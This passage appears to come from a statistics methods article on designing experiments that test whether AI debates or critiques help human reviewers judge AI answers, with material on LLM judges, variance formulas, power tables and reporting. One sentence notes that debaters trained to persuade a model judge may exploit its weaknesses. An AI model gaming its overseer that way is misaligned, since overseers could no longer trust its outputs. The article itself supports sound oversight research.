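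All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If the average correlation stayed at 0.391, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6 independent votes. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 votes, although the answer key was people's majority view, which favours the human annotators. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more errors in common.

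The Obuchowski-Rockette method estimates the covariance between judges' errors, so it can account for judges who miss the same cases, but it cannot correct for a sample of judges that is too uniform. If shared training makes nine models gain similar amounts from debate, the estimated judge-by-condition variance will be small and the confidence interval narrow, even if people's gains would vary widely. It is safer to treat the models as fixed, name their exact versions and instructions, and limit the conclusion to them.

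### What repeated runs can and cannot measure

Running one model 100 times does not produce 100 judges. It is like having Ana, the invented code reviewer, assess the same program 100 times with her memory erased in between. The results would show how consistent she is but not how she compares with Ben.

A model can give consistent judgments across repeated runs and still disagree with other models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of items the same score in all three runs but agreed only moderately with a second judge model (0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement). *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 86% agreement between runs of one model and 76% between different models. Some models are much less consistent across runs. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases from one benchmark.

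Language models can easily judge the same item several times, which shows how consistent each judge is. Most human studies can't show this because each judge reads each case only once. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) runs each model judge three times on every item to measure this consistency. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), every model scores every essay repeatedly.

In a debate experiment, a model could judge each of four transcripts per question ten times, which would separate its inconsistency from differences in debate quality. It could also judge every question with and without help, with no washout period. This could show, for example, whether critiques mislead the model occasionally on any question or every time on a few, though the results would apply only to that model.

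### Verdicts that depend on the last verdict

Repeated verdicts are independent only if each case gets a fresh conversation. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, had three models accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders, with all 30 in one conversation each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

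Up to about 3 points of this gap could arise because accepting a good proposal leaves a slightly weaker set of proposals. But all three language models showed the effect in a mixed-effects regression that accounted for each proposal's quality. For Claude Haiku 4.5, each of the last three verdicts had an effect.

Each model was also stricter in some conversations than in others. If GPT-5.4-mini had a 50% chance of accepting a proposal in an average conversation, it would have about a 25% chance of accepting it in a conversation one standard deviation stricter, and about a 75% chance in one that was one standard deviation more lenient.

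Even with random ordering, a test can find false differences between groups. In simulations, Li and Ding compared two groups of proposals with the same average quality, but quality varied much more in one group. A test on average acceptance rates found a false difference 18% of the time with 30 orderings and 55% with 150. They define quality on the log-odds scale, and groups with the same average log-odds can have different average acceptance rates. Average percentages are still the right measure for an experimenter who wants to know the share of correct verdicts. The experimenter can avoid the order effect more easily by starting a new conversation for every case.

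### CyclicJudge: more questions cannot fix a biased judge

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) and *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) address a slightly different use of model judges, in which a model grades work in place of a person. Their methods also show what model verdicts can add to an oversight experiment.

Zhu and colleagues use generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that splits the variation in scores among sources such as raters and tasks, then predicts how reliable other designs would be. They had five models score answers to 80 conversational questions, called scenarios, from 1 to 10. The variance of an AI system's average score is:

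σ²(scenario) / *n* + σ²(generation) / (*n* × *m*) + σ²(residual) / (*n* × *m* × *K*) + [σ²(judge) / *K*] × (*P* − *K*) / (*P* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of scenarios, *m* is the number of answers the system generates for each, and *K* is the number of judges chosen from a pool of *P*. The judge term does not contain *n*, so adding scenarios does not reduce it.

For answers by Qwen 2.5 7B, the four variances are 1.530, 0.266, 1.486 and 0.947, in the order of the formula. With one answer per scenario, they give these standard errors:

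| Design | Scores needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, 80 scenarios | 80 | 0.99 |
| One judge, 800 scenarios | 800 | 0.98 |
| All five judges, 80 scenarios | 400 | 0.16 |
| Five judges taking turns, 80 scenarios | 80 | 0.20 |

In the CyclicJudge method, the judges take turns. Each one scores a fifth of the scenarios, so the lenient and strict judges offset each other without any extra scoring.

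They cancel exactly only because the formula treats the five models as the entire population. If all five overrate long answers, that error remains but the formula omits it. Treating the five as a sample from a large population raises the standard error for all five judges from 0.16 to about 0.51. Choosing between these treatments is the same as choosing whether to treat radiologists as fixed or random, and it matters more here than the choice of design.

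A judge's general leniency also cancels out when the same judge's scores for two systems are compared, but a preference for one system does not. Qwen scored its own answers 8.02 and GPT-5.2's 7.91, while GPT-5.2 scored Qwen's answers 6.10 and its own 8.67. The equivalent in an oversight experiment is judge-by-condition variance, which can be averaged out only by adding judges, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* also notes.

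### evalstats: correcting model verdicts with human ones

Arawjo's software, evalstats, estimates a model's bias by comparing its scores with people's on a random subset of the items, then corrects the results for all the items. If a model gives 300 essays an average score of 3.4, but scores a random 30 of them 0.2 higher on average than people do, the simplest corrected average is 3.2. The confidence interval also allows for uncertainty in the correction.

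The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the model's scores and people's:

effective human labels = *L* / [1 − ρ² × (1 − *L* / *N*)]

*L* is the number of items that people scored, and *N* is the total number of items. With 30 human labels, 300 items and ρ² = 0.4, the result is 30 / 0.64, or about 47, so the model's scores are equivalent to about 17 extra human labels. Even with unlimited model scores, the result could not exceed 50.

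Model scores need the correction even when they agree well with human scores. In one of Arawjo's examples, six models scored 860 student texts on four topics. Their averaged scores agreed well with human scores (weighted kappa 0.66) but differed significantly between topics (*p* = 0.0002), whereas human scores for all 860 texts did not (*p* = 0.47). The models had overrated one topic and underrated another. After correction with 30 human labels per topic, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31).

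An oversight researcher could apply this method by having people judge some debate transcripts and a model judge all of them. This would reduce the uncertainty due to the choice of cases, but not the choice of people. If five people supplied all the human verdicts, the formula would overstate the gain because it treats those verdicts as independent. A model that only imitates a typical participant, without judging the same transcripts as people, doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

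### Planning a human study with model judges

Model judges are useful for finding faults in an experiment before people take part. They can reveal questions that are too easy without help, transcripts in which the debater with the right answer concedes, and instructions that change the result. They can also give a rough idea of how much transcripts vary in quality, and they provide realistic data for testing the analysis.

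The variance among language-model judges is a much less reliable guide to how many people to recruit. Suppose the true gains from debate have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across models and 8 across people. If the average gain is 5 points and noise from cases is negligible, a calculation using the models' standard deviation would give four judges as enough for 80% power, but the study would need about 22 people.

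The other variances can mislead too. A model on its most predictable settings has almost no random error, so it makes human verdicts look less noisy than they are. If a model learned the answers in training, the questions it gets wrong will differ from those people get wrong, which distorts the case-by-condition variance. Even the direction of the effect may differ, as in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where debate made people more accurate and several models less accurate. If developers trained the debaters to persuade a particular model judge, the debaters may exploit weaknesses that people don't share.

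A small human pilot is therefore a better way to estimate judge-by-condition variance, though the estimate will be imprecise. If the pilot uses the same cases and transcripts the models judged, it will also show how well the models' verdicts predict people's.

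## A worked design for a debate or critique experiment

Suppose a company's AI model answers yes-or-no questions about tax, contract law and medicine, and reviewers without training in those subjects have to accept or reject each answer. The company wants to know whether a written critique by a second AI model would help them. The hypothetical experiment below would work in much the same way with debates.

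### The claim and the comparisons

Researchers should write down the claim before they choose any numbers. In this design, the claim is that critiques by this version of the critic raise the share of correct verdicts that online workers without specialist training reach on answers from this question bank. Judges and cases are therefore random factors, while the two AI models are fixed factors. The claim covers only judges with about as much practice as those in the experiment, since people may judge differently after longer use.

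In both conditions, the judge reads the question and the AI's answer, has eight minutes, accepts or rejects the answer, and then rates her confidence. The only difference is that in the assisted condition she also sees a critique of the answer. The software writes a new critique for every assisted judgment, so one unusually bad critique can't mislead everyone who sees that case.

Two other comparisons, the score from accepting every answer and the score from always following the critic, need no extra judges. The second requires the critic to end each critique with its own verdict. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) made a similar comparison for doctors, which was harder because treatment plans have no simple right answer. To estimate the result of always following the AI, it sampled decisions that doctors had made without the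 AI but that happened to agree with its advice.

To choose the cases, the researchers have the model answer a large set of questions, and specialists check the answer key without seeing any critiques. The researchers then randomly draw two-thirds of the cases from the model's right answers and one-third from its wrong ones. Using wrong answers for half the cases would give the best estimate of how often judges catch errors, but judges might then trust the model less than they would at work. No two questions should depend on the same fact or document, so that 60 questions provide 60 independent cases.

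The primary outcome is the percentage of correct verdicts across all cases. An overseer who accepts every answer scores exactly 67%. The researchers also report accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers, so that others can calculate the effect at a different AI error rate.

### A layout in which nobody repeats a case

The first version of the experiment has 40 judges and 60 cases. The researchers randomly divide the judges into two groups and the cases into two sets, with ten wrong answers in each set:

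| | Cases in set A (30) | Cases in set B (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (20 judges) | With critique | Without critique |
| Group 2 (20 judges) | Without critique | With critique |

Each judge sees 30 cases with a critique and 30 without. Each case gets 20 verdicts in each condition, for a total of 2,400 judgments, or 1,200 per condition. Half the judges in each group start with the assisted cases.

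Judd, Westfall and Kenny call this the counterbalanced design in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. They take it from a 2014 paper by Westfall, Kenny and Judd, which calculates the statistical power of five designs in which a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) combines three experiments with radiologists that illustrate the alternatives. In one, 159 radiologists judged some cases with AI and different cases without it. In another, 35 radiologists reviewed 50 cases without AI and then reviewed the same cases with it, so the comparison mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of a second look. Using separate cases avoids that problem, and swapping the sets between groups balances case difficulty across the two conditions.

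### Where the uncertainty comes from

The model for a single verdict is the one used earlier for debates, with the debater and transcript terms folded into ε:

*X* = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + Cₖ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + (τC)ᵢₖ + ε

The estimated gain is the average of the 1,200 assisted verdicts minus the average of the 1,200 unassisted ones.

Ana's general ability, Rⱼ, cancels out. If she is 10 points better than the average judge, she adds 10 points to 30 of the verdicts in each condition, which raises both averages by 0.25 points. Case difficulty, Cₖ, cancels out for the same reason. A case that is 20 points harder than average takes 20 points off 20 of the verdicts in each condition, which lowers both averages by 0.33 points.

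Ana's interaction term does not cancel, because (τR)ᵢⱼ has one value for her with critiques and another without. If each value has variance V(judge × condition), the difference between them has twice that variance, and averaging over *J* judges divides it by *J*. The same reasoning applies to the *K* cases. The residual, ε, is different for every verdict, so with *N* judgments per condition it contributes 2V(residual) / *N*. Altogether:

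variance of the gain = 2V(judge × condition) / *J* + 2V(case × condition) / *K* + 2V(residual) / *N*

The statistics blog post *planning for precision* (2017) derives the same formula from an analysis of variance.

In the formula above, V(judge × condition) is half the variance of judges' true gains, but software may define the interaction variances differently. A mixed model with the conditions coded as −½ and +½ reports the full variance of the gains, while one with −1 and +1 reports a quarter of it. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* and its online power calculator use −1 and +1, so the formula's two interaction variances have to be halved before they are entered. In the example below, entering them without halving would raise the smallest detectable gain from 9.6 points to 12.8.

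### What 40 judges and 60 cases can detect

Suppose the three variances are 0.005, 0.02 and 0.16. The first gives judges' true gains a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (√(2 × 0.005) = 0.1), so if the average gain were 10 points, about one judge in six would do worse with critiques. The second gives true gains a standard deviation of 20 points between cases.

These values are plausible together. If judges are right 65% of the time, a single verdict has a total variance of 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The three assumed variances add up to 0.185, which leaves 0.0425 for differences in judges' general ability and cases' difficulty.

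The variance of the gain is then:

2 × 0.005 / 40 + 2 × 0.02 / 60 + 2 × 0.16 / 1,200 = 0.00025 + 0.00067 + 0.00027 = 0.00118

The standard error is the square root, 3.4 points. For 80% power at the usual 5% level, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 9.6 points. (Allowing for the limited number of judges and cases, with about 63 degrees of freedom, raises this to 9.8.)

A researcher who treated all the judgments as independent would get a standard error of √(2 × 0.2275 / 1,200), or 1.9 points, and would expect to detect a gain of 5.5 points. The actual chance of detecting that gain is about 35%. A gain of 6.9 points, which Rahman and colleagues measured after debates, would reach significance only about half the time.

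The layout already makes much smaller gains detectable. If each judge worked in only one condition, as in Carro and colleagues' comparison of debate with consultancy, and 0.0125 of the remaining variance came from judges' general ability, the detectable gain would rise from 9.6 to 14.5 points for the same number of judgments.

### More judges, more cases or fewer cases each

The experiment has to be more precise, but some ways of improving precision cost much more than others. Recchia and colleagues provide realistic figures for the judges' time. In their first experiment, the tutorial took a median of 18 minutes and the four questions a median of 29, and participants earned about £17 an hour. The table uses these figures and assumes that checking the answer key costs £40 per case.

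| Judges | Cases | Cases per judge | Total judgments | Standard error | Detectable gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 60 | 2,400 | 3.4 | 9.6 | £7,500 |
| 80 | 60 | 60 | 4,800 | 3.0 | 8.5 | £12,700 |
| 40 | 120 | 120 | 4,800 | 2.7 | 7.5 | £14,900 |
| 40 | 120 | 60 | 2,400 | 2.9 | 8.2 | £9,900 |
| 200 | 60 | 12 | 2,400 | 3.1 | 8.8 | £8,400 |
| 200 | 120 | 12 | 2,400 | 2.5 | 7.1 | £10,800 |

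*Standard errors and gains are in percentage points. Costs leave out recruitment fees, software and the researchers' own time.*

Doubling the judges lowers the smallest detectable gain only from 9.6 to 8.5 points, because the 60 cases still account for most of the uncertainty. With unlimited judges it would be 7.2. As in radiology, more judges can't make up for too few cases. Judd, Westfall and Kenny think many psychologists overlook this, and cite a review of one research area in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 stimuli.

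Doubling the cases works better, but if every judge sees all 120, the number of judgments doubles too. In the last three rows, each judge sees only some of the cases. The researchers divide the cases into blocks, give each block to different judges, and swap the conditions within each block as before. With 40 judges and two blocks of 60 cases, the detectable gain falls to 8.2 points without any extra judgments. *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* recommends this approach when each response takes a lot of effort.

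Spreading the original 2,400 judgments over 200 judges instead of 40 has a smaller effect, reducing the detectable gain to 8.8 points. Extra cases in this design also reduce the risk that the result depends on a few unusual questions. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* concludes that adding people gives psychologists more power than adding trials, but that advice suits experiments in which extra trials only measure each person more precisely.

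The best option in the table combines both changes. With 200 judges, 120 cases and 12 cases per judge, the experiment can detect a gain of 7.1 points, and it costs less than doubling either the judges or the cases in the original layout. It has ten blocks, each with 12 cases and 20 judges. Four of the AI's answers in each block are wrong, and each judge sees two of those with a critique and two without.

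The twelve cases in this version are too few to measure any one judge's gain or to show what happens after weeks of practice. A company whose reviewers are a small permanent team would learn more from 40 judges with 60 cases each, and should spend any extra money on cases. The same is true if the judges are scarce specialists. If each judgment took as long as the code reviews in McAleese and colleagues' study, the price of checking extra cases would hardly matter.

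### If the assumptions are wrong

The three variances are guesses, so it is worth checking how much depends on them:

| Assumption | 40 judges, 60 cases | 200 judges, 120 cases |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 9.6 | 7.1 |
| Judges' gains vary by 5 points, not 10 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Judges' gains vary by 20 points | 12.3 | 7.9 |
| Cases' gains vary by 10 points, not 20 | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Cases' gains vary by 30 points | 12.6 | 9.1 |
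| Residual variance is 0.20, not 0.16 | 9.9 | 7.5 |

*Detectable gain in percentage points. "Vary by" refers to the standard deviation of true gains.*

With 200 judges, differences between judges hardly affect the detectable gain, which is useful because this variance is hard to estimate in advance. Variation between cases matters much more in both versions. If the effect of critiques varied across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, greatly helping on some and misleading people on others, the larger experiment would need about 270 cases instead of 120 to keep the detectable gain at 7.1 points.

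The experiment estimates the gain on the AI's wrong answers less precisely than the overall gain, because the AI is wrong in only 40 of the 120 cases. If the same variances apply, the experiment can detect a gain of about 12 points when the AI is wrong and about 9 points when it is right. If the company cares most about catching errors, it should make that the primary outcome and include more wrong answers.

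### The pilot

A pilot with 40 judges and 24 cases, in two blocks like those of the main experiment, would cost about £2,200. It would show whether the time limit is reasonable, whether the judges understand the instructions, and whether the questions are too easy without help.

The pilot would also give a rough estimate of the variances. If the true V(case × condition) is 0.02, the pilot's estimate of it would have a standard error of about 0.011. The estimate of V(judge × condition) would have a standard error of about 0.0075, which is larger than the assumed value of 0.005, so the pilot could easily find no difference between judges even if there is one. The researchers should plan for somewhat larger variances than the pilot's estimates.

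The sample size should be based on the gain the experiment is meant to detect, not the gain estimated from the pilot. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) fitted a mixed model to a pilot with 57 people and kept the estimated variances, but replaced the estimated effects with those the study was meant to detect. It then simulated experiments with 100 to 500 people and found that 300 would give over 80% power. For the critique experiment, the simulation should include cases as well as judges and assume a true gain of 7 points. Running the planned analysis on the simulated data would also show whether the software can fit the model.

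The main experiment then uses new judges and new cases. If critiques do badly on tax questions in the pilot, for example, the researchers may redefine the question bank and narrow the claim, but they shouldn't quietly drop the questions on which critiques failed.

### The main analysis

The main analysis is a linear mixed model of the verdicts, scored 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. In the widely used R package *lme4*, it is:

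`correct ~ condition + block + (condition | judge) + (condition | case)`

The last two terms let judges differ in ability and gain, and cases differ in difficulty and gain. With the conditions coded as −½ and +½, the coefficient for condition is the average gain, and the researchers report it with a 95% interval. A logistic model can serve as a check, but its main result is in log-odds, whereas the claim is about percentages.

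Researchers also have to decide in advance whom to exclude. Recchia and colleagues excluded and replaced people who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong. Such rules can distort a comparison between separate groups. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) excluded 38, 19 and 9 people from its three AI-assisted groups but many more from the group without AI. After the first 400 participants, the researchers had to stop assigning people completely at random to fill all the groups. If only the most careful people remain in the unassisted group, AI help will look less useful than it is.

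In the balanced layout, excluding a judge removes her verdicts from both conditions, and a replacement judges the same cases. Excluding individual verdicts, for example because they took too long, could still favour one condition.

### If the model does not converge

In *Parsimonious Mixed Models*, Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argue that when software can't fit a mixed model, the model is usually too complex for the data. One experiment they reanalyzed had 56 people and 32 items, and the full model had 72 variances and covariances to estimate. They found that three variances were enough, and the conclusions about the experimental effects stayed the same. They recommend removing terms that the data don't support.

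For this experiment, that advice is risky because the hardest terms to estimate are the differences in gains between judges and between cases, and the standard error has to include both. Suppose the analyst removes them and keeps only the differences in judges' ability and cases' difficulty. If critiques had no average effect, the test should find a significant one 5% of the time, but it would find one about 18% of the time with 200 judges and 120 cases, and about 32% of the time with 40 judges and 60 cases.

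Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, acknowledge that leaving out such terms can produce more false positives, but show that including every term can greatly reduce power. They prefer to use a statistical criterion to choose which terms to keep. Here it is safer to keep the terms and accept some loss of power, because a pilot or small experiment can easily fail to detect a variance that matters.

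The researchers should therefore write down the order in which they will simplify the model before they see the data, as the infant-learning project *ManyBabies 3* did. They first try other fitting algorithms, which is also the first step in the preregistered plan of *Social learning of emotion and its implication for memory*. They then remove the correlations between ability and gain, and between difficulty and gain, but keep the differences in gains themselves. If the model still fails, they switch to another method.

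**Calculating the variance directly.** With complete data, the balanced layout doesn't need a mixed model at all. The analyst calculates each judge's gain and each case's gain, and then:

variance of the gain = (variance of judges' gains) / *J* + (variance of cases' gains) / *K* − 2V(residual) / *N*

The analyst calculates both variances within sets of judges, or of cases, that had the same assignment, so that an easy set of questions doesn't look like a difference between judges. Both variances include the residual noise, so the formula subtracts it once, as the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz method does. With the assumed values for 200 judges and 120 cases, the formula gives 0.0633 / 200 + 0.072 / 120 − 0.00027 = 0.00065, or the same standard error of 2.5 points. If the first two terms imply a negative variance for judges' or cases' true gains, the analyst sets that variance to zero.

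**Resampling judges and cases.** If some data are missing, the analyst can use a bootstrap that resamples judges and cases separately. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) did this with 32 clinicians and 192 patients. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) shows that the method works even with very uneven data but overestimates the variance. The analyst can calculate and subtract the excess, which is about twice the variance from resampling single judgments. Without this correction, the standard error in this experiment would be about 3.8 points instead of 2.5. According to simulations in *Bootstrap with Clustering in Two or More Dimensions* (2017), false-positive rates are closer to the intended 5% if the analyst divides each resampled result by its own standard error.

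### What to publish

Papers often leave out details that other researchers need to interpret or repeat an experiment. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on tests of AI models that work with images. Of the 49 that reported a human baseline, only one stated a time limit. Of the 51 radiology studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed, 28 did not make clear whether the readers knew what share of the patients had the disease.

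A paper on the critique experiment should include:

- **The claim**, with the populations of judges and cases it covers and the exact versions of both AI models.
- **The judges:** how many there were, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and what resources they could use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI safety evaluations, asks for most of this whenever developers compare a model with people.
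- **The cases:** where they came from, how the researchers selected them, who checked the answers, how often the AI was wrong, and what the judges knew about its error rate.
- **The procedure:** the assignment of judges and cases, the order of conditions, the time limit, and the number of exclusions in each group with the reasons.
- **The results:** accuracy in both conditions, the gain with its 95% interval, separate results for the AI's right and wrong answers, and the scores from always accepting the answer and always following the critic.
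- **The variances:** all three from the formula, plus those for judges' ability and cases' difficulty, with the coding of the conditions.
- **The data:** one row per judgment, with anonymous codes for the judge and the case, the condition, the position in the judge's sequence, the verdict, the confidence rating, the time taken, the right answer and the critique itself.

Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment especially needs to know how the researchers selected the cases. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a replication needs new stimuli as well as new participants, and often more stimuli than the original.
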